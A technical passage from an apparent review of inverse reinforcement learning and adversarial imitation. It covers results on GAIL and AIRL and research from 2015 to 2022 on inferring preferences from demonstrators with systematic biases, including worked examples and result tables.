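| Whole-trajectory method, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward was almost as good as the true one. The disabled ant scored only 41 per cent as high with it as with the true reward, but did learn to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, while the other methods failed to move it forward. The contrast between the two AIRL rows is the best evidence for the theory, since the algorithm is the same and only the reward's inputs differ.

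Restricting the reward to depend only on state can lower imitation performance when the environment stays the same. On the half-cheetah imitation task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward, slightly above the demonstrator's 1,811, but only 892 with a state-only reward. A user who doesn't know whether the demonstrator's reward depends on actions can't tell from the demonstrations which version to trust.

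### What alternation saves and what it costs

GAIL's humanoid experiment ran for 1,500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 75 million steps in all. Ho and Ermon say that GAIL generally needed about as much interaction as training the demonstrators on the true reward, which is one forward problem. At that rate, an algorithm that solved the forward problem completely for each of thirty candidate rewards would have needed over two billion steps.

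The method needs few demonstrations, since the 80 it used contained only about 4,000 steps in total, but 75 million steps of practice is still a lot. A robot arm that takes 20 actions a second, the rate in one of the Guided Cost Learning simulations, would need 43 days without a break to complete them. Guided Cost Learning needed only about a hundred runs on the PR2 because its linear models of the dynamics let it learn more from each run, but it only suits tasks where such models are accurate.

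Alternating between policy and discriminator updates can also fail to converge. Suppose the demonstrator divides trips equally between two routes and the learner always takes the first. The discriminator then gives the second route a higher reward. If the learner switches to it completely, the discriminator soon gives the first route the higher reward again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Limiting the size of each policy step reduces the problem, but neither Ho and Ermon nor Fu and colleagues proved that their alternating updates reach equilibrium. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, by Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, lists potential instability and bias built into the reward among the practical problems of adversarial imitation. For example, GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so in a task that ends when the agent falls over, the learner gains by staying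 upright even if it does nothing else that the demonstrator did.

A reward from an unfinished or imperfect run may be meaningless for behaviour that the current policy doesn't produce. Fu and colleagues found that the discriminator can stop penalising bad behaviour once the policy stops producing it. A new policy trained from scratch will produce that behaviour again, and the final reward may not discourage it. Fu and colleagues therefore trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one, which they said reduced the effect somewhat.

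Researchers still use these methods as starting points. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls GAIL the best-known work of its kind. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) builds on the Guided Cost Learning objective but updates the reward and policy after each new observation. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues argue that the nested loops in Guided Cost Learning need long trajectories and large batches to converge, which makes them unsuitable for learning while the demonstrator is still acting. Other researchers have since developed single-loop methods with proofs of convergence.

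None of these changes made the demonstrator model more realistic. The demonstrators in the GAIL and AIRL experiments were policies trained on the true reward, so the experiments did not test what happens when people make systematic mistakes. AIRL's $f$ approaches $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ whatever process produced the choices, and only the soft-optimal assumption justifies treating $f$ as an advantage. For the person in the earlier example who wants C but goes left from B 60 per cent of the time, $f$ at equilibrium is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher for left than for right. Since $g(B)$ and $h(B)$ are the same for both moves, $h$ must be 0.45 higher in A than in C, so AIRL ranks A above C.

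## 2015 to 2019: systematic mistakes and the limits of behaviour as evidence

The noisy models of the demonstrator suit random mistakes, which vary from one occasion to the next. A driver who misjudges the traffic may take one slow road on Monday and another on Tuesday, but over many trips will still take the best route more often than any other. A systematic mistake goes the same way every time. Someone who always underestimates how long work takes will start late for every deadline, so an observer will see only late starts, however many deadlines they watch.

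In an interview with Filan (2020), the AI researcher Rohin Shah explained that the Boltzmann-rational model treats mistakes as random. If the reward is correct, a person who makes the same mistake every time is therefore like someone whose coin lands tails on every toss. In practice, inference with this model treats the habit as a preference, as in the example of the person in the corridor who confuses left with right.

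From 2015, several researchers studied how to infer rewards from people who make systematic mistakes, and whether anyone can do it from behaviour alone.

### A treat now or a meal later

Suppose a person can take a treat worth 2 now or wait two steps for a meal worth 4. By their own considered standards, the right discount factor is 0.9, so the meal is worth $0.9^2\times 4=3.24$ today and they should wait. But when they choose, they plan with a discount factor of 0.5, which reduces the meal's value to $0.5^2\times 4=1$, so they take the treat.

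An observer who assumes the person is optimal and has a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that $0.81M\le 2$, where $M$ is the value of the meal. The meal can therefore be worth at most 2.47, which rules out the true value of 4.

Allowing for noise does not help. Suppose the person chooses noisily between the treat at 2 and the meal at 1, with a rationality parameter of 1. They take the treat with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the treat's value and the rationality parameter, but still assumes a discount factor of 0.9, looks for the $M$ that gives the same percentage:

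$$2-0.81M=\log\frac{0.731}{0.269}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M=1.23.$$

If the observer doesn't know the rationality parameter either, the estimate can be anything below 2.47 but never 4, because the model always gives the better option the higher probability.

More data makes the observer more confident but no more accurate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for $M$ narrows from about 0.7 to 1.8 after 100 choices to between 1.18 and 1.29 after 10,000.

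An assistant that plans with the fitted reward compares 2 for the treat with $0.81\times 1.23=1$ for the meal and always picks the treat. Under the true reward, with a discount factor of 0.9, that choice loses $3.24-2=1.24$ each time. A program that copied the person would wait for the meal 27 per cent of the time and lose 0.91 on average.

Observing choices at other delays would help. If the meal is one step away, the person values it at 2 and chooses evenly, and the same observer estimates its worth at 2.22. If the meal is available at once, the estimate is 4. Three different estimates for the same meal suggest that the model is wrong. An observer who treats the discount factor $\delta$ as unknown can use the two delayed cases to solve $M\delta=2$ and $M\delta^2=1$, which gives $\delta=0.5$ and $M=4$. This works because the observer assumes that the meal's value and the noise are the same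 at every delay.

But the choices cannot show whether the discount factor of 0.5 is a mistake. The person may really care that little about what happens two steps from now. If so, the treat is the right choice, and an assistant that makes them wait serves them badly.

### Inferring preferences together with biases

An observer who suspects a particular bias can build it into the demonstrator model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists use to explain temptation and procrastination. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ sets the strength of the bias. A person who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, they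 take the $100 after all. A fixed discount factor never produces this switch, because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

Planning then depends on whether people foresee their own changes of mind. A "Naive" agent expects to keep valuing things as it does now, while a "Sophisticated" agent predicts its later choices correctly. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice and Beth walk through a grid of streets to find lunch. Alice, who is Naive, takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who has similar tastes but is Sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

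Alice's walk is informative even though she never reaches the cafe. Suppose $k$ is 1, the shop is three steps from her starting point and the cafe is five. A doughnut worth $D$ counts as $D/4$ at the start and a cafe meal worth $V$ counts as $V/6$, so she heads for the cafe only if $V$ is more than $1.5D$. At the shop door the doughnut counts in full and the meal, two steps further on, counts as $V/3$, so she gives in only if $V$ is less than $3D$. An observer who knows that she is Naive can conclude that she values the cafe meal between one and a half and three times as much as the doughnut. An optimal agent with either preference would not take her route, since another branch of the doughnut shop is closer to her starting point.

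The model of Evans and colleagues has the form of a noisy planner whose values include the bias. In state $s$, for an action that lies $d$ steps in the future,

$$P(a\mid s,d)\propto e^{\beta\,EU_{s,d}(a)},\qquad EU_{s,d}(a)=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\bigl[EU_{s',d+1}(a')\bigr],$$

where $U$ is the utility, or reward. A Naive agent predicts its next action $a'$ as if the delay were still $d+1$. A Sophisticated agent predicts $a'$ with the delay reset to zero, which is how it will really choose when the time comes. To represent false beliefs, Evans and colleagues replaced the state with the agent's probabilities for each state, which the agent updates as it observes more.

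They then inferred the utilities, the beliefs, the agent's type, $k$ and the noise together. They put a grid of values on each unknown, computed how an agent with each combination of values would act, and weighted each combination by how probable it made the observed actions. Each combination of reward and bias requires solving a separate planning problem. Suppose there are three restaurants and ten possible utilities for each. Inferring the utilities alone takes 1,000 planning problems. Adding ten possible beliefs, ten values of $k$ and ten noise levels raises that to a million. At one second per problem, the time increases from 17 minutes to nearly twelve days. Evans and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using very small grids and few unknowns.

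Evans and colleagues compared the inferred preferences with people's judgements, because the agents were imaginary and had no true preferences to check against. In one experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated highest the explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In another, people wrote their own explanations without knowing the agent's tastes or knowledge. They mentioned temptation less often than they supposed that the agent did not know a nearer shop was open, or liked one branch better than the other. The model ranked the same three explanations highest.

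In the last experiment, fifty people saw an agent choose the doughnut shop on two trips and the cafe on one, then judged which it preferred. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the people thought it did, with a reported margin of 7 points. An even split is within that margin, so the experiment is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the cafe, but better evidence that they do not simply count choices. Evans and colleagues named finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority, since people's inferences about one another can also be wrong.

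### Good predictions from the wrong preferences

Modelling a person's bias helps only if the model assumes the right bias. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans warned that an observer can be wrong about what a person is able to do, what they know and what they are planning, and that each error leads the observer to infer a false preference. If someone walks to a cafe that has closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their password, the observer may infer that they enjoy resetting it.

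Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work has a utility of −1, finishing earns an unknown reward $R$, and finishing later is very slightly worse. A fully rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never, but the simulated Alice waits until the last possible day. After six days, an algorithm that assumed she was optimal apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to $R$ being below 1, meaning that she did not care enough to do the work. When she finally did the task, the estimate returned to about where it had started, because only a very high level of noise could explain the whole sequence. An algorithm that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to $R$ being below 1.

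Checking a model's predictions is the usual way to find its faults, but this can favour a model that is wrong about a person's preferences. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of their actions correctly. A theory that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person plans would bring it below 99 per cent. The two theories' predictions differ more when a short cut to the goal appears, since only someone who enjoys the task would ignore it.

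Steinhardt and Evans doubt that the correct theory can be relied on to predict the details of behaviour better than a wrong one. They accept that it is reasonable to expect this, since a person working towards a goal does the boring task in a recognisably different way. But they cite language modelling, where linguists' theories about the tree structure of sentences had not led to better predictions of the next word than models that ignored that structure.

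Steinhardt's companion essay, *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, distinguishes this kind of error from overfitting, which happens when a flexible model fits the noise in too little data. More data fixes overfitting but not misspecification, because a misspecified model has a different best fit in each situation, and more data from one situation only settles the fit for that situation. In the example of the treat and the meal, the observer's best fit changed with the delay. Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions in many hypothetical situations instead of one, which would reveal the mistake in inferring that someone loves boring tasks.

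Predicting a person's behaviour accurately would not always be enough to establish what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, real and hypothetical. Most people would still hesitate to conclude that an assistant should offer him cigarettes, because of what they know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that it is easy to turn this knowledge into a formal model or a test of prediction.

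### Unlimited data and computing power

In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015), Christiano considered a simplified version of the general problem, with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered this version of IRL wide open, even though it removes limits on the computation needed for planning, the shortage of demonstrations and the problem of unseen situations.

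The difficulty arises when an assistant is meant to do better than the demonstrator. The table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so an assistant that follows it will repeat their mistakes. To improve on them, it needs an error model that specifies which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard, so Christiano calls this model "the main affair". Normal machine learning cannot supply it, because it works by making predictions more accurate, and the table's predictions are already perfect. He thought that writing down how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals was unlikely to be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

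Christiano thought IRL could still be useful in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is good enough. He expected it to fail for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences. He also allowed that the general question may have no good answer. On a principled account, the human brain might well turn out to optimise reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's values.

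### Planners, rewards and Occam's razor

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) turned this concern into a theorem. The paper describes a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is its term for the demonstrator model, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

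The theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward unless the observer assumes something about the planner. If the demonstrator is known to be optimal, watching the same person in many environments reduces the ambiguity about their reward. Without an assumption about the planner, these extra observations do not help, because for any reward some planner can account for the behaviour in all the environments.

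An assistant that knows nothing about the planner has no safe choice either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that every policy has some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose an assistant must choose between two options whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it commits to one, the person may value that option at −1 and the other at 1, a loss of 2. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst average loss to 1, the lowest possible.

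Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though a planner that ignores its reward and contains a complete list of someone's actions seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and found three degenerate pairs that are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. The first combines the planner that always returns $\pi$ with a reward of zero. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both signs, so the planner seeks the lowest reward and following $\pi$ earns −1.

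The table shows these three pairs, plus the intended pair and its negative, for the person who takes the treat, this time without noise. The last column gives the choice of an assistant that maximises the reward with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Planner | Reward for treat | Reward for meal | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the treat whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Seeks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Treat |
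| Seeks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Meal |
| Maximises with a discount factor of 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Meal |
| Minimises with a discount factor of 0.5 | −2 | −4 | Treat |

All five rows predict the person's behaviour perfectly, and they disagree about what to do for them.

The proof that the degenerate pairs are simple works by constructing them. Take any compatible pair $(p,R)$. A program that has it can run $p$ on $R$ to obtain $\pi$, and a few more lines turn $\pi$ into any of the degenerate pairs. If $K$ is the complexity and $c$ is the length of those extra lines, then

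$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le K(p,R)+c\quad\text{for every compatible } (p,R).$$

Negation is also a short operation, so $K(-p,-R)$ and $K(p,R)$ differ by at most $c$. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot strongly favour a sensible account of a person over one in which they want the exact opposite but act against what they want.

### How far the argument reaches

These inequalities hold only in a programming language with short basic operations. One could invent a language in which the correct pair has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

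The inequalities also do not determine which pair is simplest. Suppose an observer has watched the treat-taker choose at hundreds of different delays and prices. The shortest description of all those choices may well be the intended one, with a discount factor of 0.5 and two fixed values. The degenerate pairs can be described by adding a few lines to it. If those lines take 10 bits, and each additional bit halves a pair's prior probability, the intended pair is about a thousand times as probable as each degenerate one. Simplicity might therefore be enough to identify the intended pair when the demonstrator has one simple bias, and the theorem does not rule this out.

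Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a human being contains far more information than the person's behaviour does. It has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In an experiment on anchoring, for example, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If an account must settle all these questions, it will be much longer than the degenerate planner-reward pairs, so a preference for simplicity will count against it.

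The paper presents this step as a conjecture. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer complained that the submitted version assumed the step without enough justification. The same reviewer noted that the result about losses was essentially the one by Everitt and colleagues, and that the real contribution was the claim about simplicity. The inference from "complex" to "more complex than necessary" is also open to doubt, because human behaviour is itself enormously complicated and the shortest program that generates it might use something like goals and biases.

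The same construction applies to ordinary science, but it usually does less harm there. Any record of physical events is compatible with the "law" that those events happen, and this law is only slightly longer than the shortest description of the record. A physicist uses the laws and the starting conditions together, so any split between them that gives the right predictions will usually do. IRL deliberately separates the reward from the planner. It keeps the reward and replaces the person's planner with a better one, so an error in the inferred reward is no longer offset by a matching error in the inferred planner.

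Preferring programs that are fast as well as short does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails too, because every degenerate pair has a trivial planner, a trivial reward, or both.

Evidence or assumptions from outside the behaviour do help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and think her cards are good, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think his cards are better. Both explanations fit the same action, but the rewards are exact opposites. If we could see in her reasoning that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, we would conclude that she wants the money. If she instead estimates it from Bob's confident manner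 and calls when it is below a half, we would conclude that she wants Bob to win. But we would first have to know what the parts of her reasoning refer to, which is far from obvious in a brain.

Restricting the problem can also make preferences identifiable. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies one-step, yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and proves that an observer can identify a person's exact preferences even when the person decides suboptimally. These preferences consist of a single trade-off between two kinds of mistake, such as a false alarm and a missed warning, whereas the theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann allows any reward and any planner.

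They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" for anything closer to ordinary life, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives and mistakes. The theorem does not affect imitation, which does not require inferring a reward.

### Learning the bias from data

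Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two fairly weak sets of assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to see how strong the assumptions have to be. They represented the planner by a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the sweeps of value iteration. The network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy, and its adjustable weights can represent biases not specified in advance. Because gradients pass through the network, an algorithm can also hold the planner fixed and adjust the reward until the predicted behaviour matches the demonstrations.

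Both sets include the assumption that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. In the interview with Filan, Shah admitted he could not state this assumption precisely, since a planner with a different rule for every map is technically still one planner. In practice, the assumption meant using a single network for all the maps and relying on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions.

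One algorithm also assumes that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, freezes it and then infers the rewards in the others. If an observer knows that the meal is worth 4 and sees the person take the treat 73 per cent of the time, the discount factor must be 0.5. The observer can then use this figure to value other delayed rewards.

The other algorithm is given none of the rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the planner network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then uses it to fit rewards to the demonstrations, and finally adjusts the planner and rewards together. It needs demonstrations from several tasks. If the observer sees only the choice with a two-step delay, a discount factor of 0.9 and a meal worth 1.23 fit perfectly, so the final stage has nothing to correct. With choices at two or more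 different delays, no single meal value fits them all at a discount factor of 0.9, so the final stage moves the planner's discount factor towards 0.5.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on random 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. They simulated six demonstrators: an optimal one, a Naive and a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one that looked only a few steps ahead, and two that overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would succeed. Each also had a noisy version. Every algorithm received 8,000 demonstrated policies, and the one with known rewards also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the true reward an optimal planner earns when it plans with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns of results use the same kind of network, trained to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent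 and then left unchanged. The last column replaces the network with an exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Bias learned, some rewards known | Bias learned, near-optimal start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
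| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions, mostly because each fixed assumption did badly on some demonstrators and the learned planners did badly on none. Systematic bias by itself did surprisingly little damage. The algorithm that assumed optimality scored about as well on the noiseless Naive demonstrator as on the optimal one. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is, and that knowing this is almost enough to do well on these grids. Assuming optimality was therefore less of a problem in this test than in the case of the treat and the meal, where the person usually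 never gets to the better option.

The exact planner did better than every network on the noiseless demonstrators, by about ten points when the demonstrator was optimal. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Part of that loss probably comes from the network's depth. It had the equivalent of ten sweeps, which carry the effect of a reward only ten cells, while opposite corners of the grid are 26 moves apart. But the exact planner failed on most of the noisy demonstrators, so its average was well below those of the learned planners. The comparison does not include an exact planner that allows for noise, which might have done better than all of them.

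When the planner and the rewards were trained together from scratch, without the near-optimal start, the average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6, about the same as for a random reward. Yet this version predicted behaviour better. For the optimal demonstrator, it got 72.4 per cent of actions right on grids with new walls, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version with the near-optimal start. As the theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann allows, the network had found a planner and a reward that together reproduced the behaviour well, although neither was meaningful on its own. Starting near optimality prevented this, at least for demonstrators who were close to optimal.

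No people took part in these experiments, and Shah and colleagues note that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. It is also unclear where an observer would get known rewards. Filan suggested a method from economics: paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets double the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. Even this assumes that people weigh probabilities correctly, but the overconfident and underconfident demonstrators do not.

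## 2019 to 2024: how far a wrong model of the demonstrator distorts the reward

Every demonstrator model is wrong to some degree, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model's error grows. Up to 2019 the evidence was mixed. Systematic bias alone did little harm on the small grids of Shah and colleagues, but in the treat-and-meal example it made the observer confident of a false value. Over the next five years several researchers studied the relation directly, first by simulating biased people and then by proving what errors each standard model can tolerate.

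### Eight biases, one at a time

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated their demonstrators because experimenters can't choose a volunteer's biases and have no independent record of the volunteer's true reward. Each simulated demonstrator plans by value iteration with one part of the Bellman equation altered.

| Altered part | Bias | What the demonstrator does |
|---|---|---|
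| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Chooses noisily, and expects to go on doing so |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to a power $n$ and rescales, so that outcomes look more certain if $n$ is above 1 |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Gives good outcomes too much or too little probability |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Compresses large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently |
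| Sum of rewards | Extremal | Cares about the best single moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Myopic discount | Uses too small a discount factor |
| Discounting | Myopic planning | Looks only $h$ steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

The main tests used 20 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. Three states each carried a reward with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw a trajectory of 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the exact probability of every reward function. Chan and colleagues scored the result by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function. An observer who ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 as equally likely has a log loss of $\log 64$, or 4.16, and one who is certain of the true reward function has a log loss of zero.

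When the observer knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight biases, all but prospect bias, had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than optimal behaviour. With 30 steps, strong optimism worked best, followed by the illusion of control with $n=0.1$ and Boltzmann noise with a $\beta$ of 10. (With $n=0.1$, the person believes that an action's possible outcomes are almost equally likely, which is the opposite of an illusion of control.) This comparison favours the biases because it sets the best of many settings for each one against a single optimal planner. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

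### Why a biased demonstrator can reveal more

An optimal demonstrator often behaves the same way under many different rewards. In a small gridworld with a hole in the ice, the optimal demonstrator always walked round the hole towards the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or 0. A myopic demonstrator who looked five steps ahead went for the smaller, nearer reward if it was worth 1 and ignored it if it was worth 0. An observer who knows about the myopia can therefore learn the value of the smaller reward from the myopic demonstrator's path, but not from the optimal one.

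Chan and colleagues express this as the mutual information between the reward parameters $\theta$ and the policy $d(\theta)$ that the demonstrator derives from them:

$$I(\theta;d(\theta))=H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid d(\theta)).$$

Here $H$ is the observer's uncertainty, before and after seeing the policy. They prove that this quantity can be zero for an optimal demonstrator and as large as possible for a Boltzmann-rational one. The proof uses one state and two actions, one worth $\theta$, a positive whole number, and the other worth nothing. The optimal demonstrator always takes the first action, which reveals nothing about $\theta$. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes it 73 per cent of the time if $\theta$ is 1 and 88 per cent if $\theta$ is 2, so the exact percentage identifies $\theta$.

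The theorem assumes that the observer sees the whole policy, which can take a lot of data to estimate. For example, the demonstrator makes a mistake about 4.5 times in 100,000 choices if $\theta$ is 10, and about 1.7 times if it is 11. The observer must also know $\beta$, since a larger reward and a more careful demonstrator have the same effect on the choice probabilities. The size of $\theta$ doesn't affect what an assistant should do in the original problem, but Chan and colleagues construct changes to the dynamics under which it does.

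They then tried a driving simulator in which a car merges into a lane between two others. The four candidate rewards differed only in the weight on keeping to a target speed, so guessing uniformly without using the behaviour gives a log loss of $\log 4$, or 1.386. The last two columns of the table come from a separate algorithm that returns one set of weights. Cosine similarity compares the direction of those weights with that of the true ones, and is 1 when they match. The return is a planner's score when it uses the learned weights, scaled so that the optimal trajectory scores 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0.

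| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in almost the same way under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing about the reward. The more myopic drivers left the road to overtake when the weight on speed was large enough. The second algorithm started its search at the true weights to avoid getting stuck, so its results are probably better than a real user would get. The results also show that a reward far from the true one can still produce fairly good behaviour, since weights with a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the true weights produced behaviour that earned 86 per cent of the best return.

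### Assuming noise where there is bias

The advantage disappears when the observer has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference on the random MDPs and in the driving simulator, but treated every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational. The resulting error was much larger than any difference in error between correctly modelled biases. It could even exceed the error from ignoring the behaviour, because the observer can become confident in the wrong reward. For example, if the 64 rewards start out equally likely and the observer ends up giving the true one a probability of 0.1 per cent, the log loss rises from 4.16 to 6.9.

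In the gridworld, for example, a myopic person who can see only the nearer reward walks to it. The Boltzmann-rational model can explain this only if the nearer reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. Part of the error probably came from the choice of $\beta$. Chan and colleagues set it to 10, which makes an action that is worse by 1 about 22,000 times less likely than the best one, so the observer treats a few biased steps as overwhelming evidence. A smaller $\beta$ would have made the observer less certain of the wrong answer.

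These results look much worse than those of Shah and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Shah and colleagues measured the reward that a planner earned, and on their grids many inferred rewards led the planner to the same square. Log loss penalises an observer for missing the exact reward function, even when the one the observer favours would produce identical behaviour.

A rough model of the bias often beat the Boltzmann-rational one. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength greatly reduced the error. Confusing one kind of myopia with another, such as a small discount factor with a short planning horizon, also caused less error than assuming random noise. But Chan and colleagues say that an observer needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from an optimal one. They suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate,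 so that their behaviour reveals more, but they did not test this on people.

### A small error built to do harm

If rough models help, one would like a guarantee that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that no such guarantee holds in general. They measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the demonstrator's real action probabilities $\pi^*$ with the model's $\tilde\pi$:

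$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)=\sum_a\pi^*(a)\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}.$$

The divergence between the demonstrator and the assumed model is zero when the two agree and grows when the person often takes actions to which the model assigns low probability. A theorem for problems with continuous actions, such as steering angles, shows that a small divergence can still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any data and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every state and for every reward, but the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value.

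The construction confines the difference between the person and the observer's model to regions so narrow that it barely affects the divergence. In an example adapted from the paper, suppose a person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. A $\theta$ near 0 favours low numbers and a $\theta$ near 1 favours high ones. The observer sees one choice, 0.99, assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. But if this person's $\theta$ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more drawn to numbers in a tiny window around 0.99 than the model predicts. Their most likely choice is then 0.99, and an observer who knew about this quirk would infer a $\theta$ near 0.

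If the window is a trillionth wide, the divergence is only about 0.01. The person picks a number in the window about once in 1,700 choices, and otherwise picks mostly low numbers, as the model predicts. The observer infers the wrong $\theta$ only because the data consist of that one rare choice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction places the quirk exactly where the data happen to be, and that the data need not be representative of what the person does. The evidence is also weak, since under the model 0.99 is only about 2.7 times as likely when $\theta$ is near 1 as when it is near 0. Maximum likelihood still gives the extreme value, while a Bayesian observer would remain unsure.

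### When the error stays in proportion

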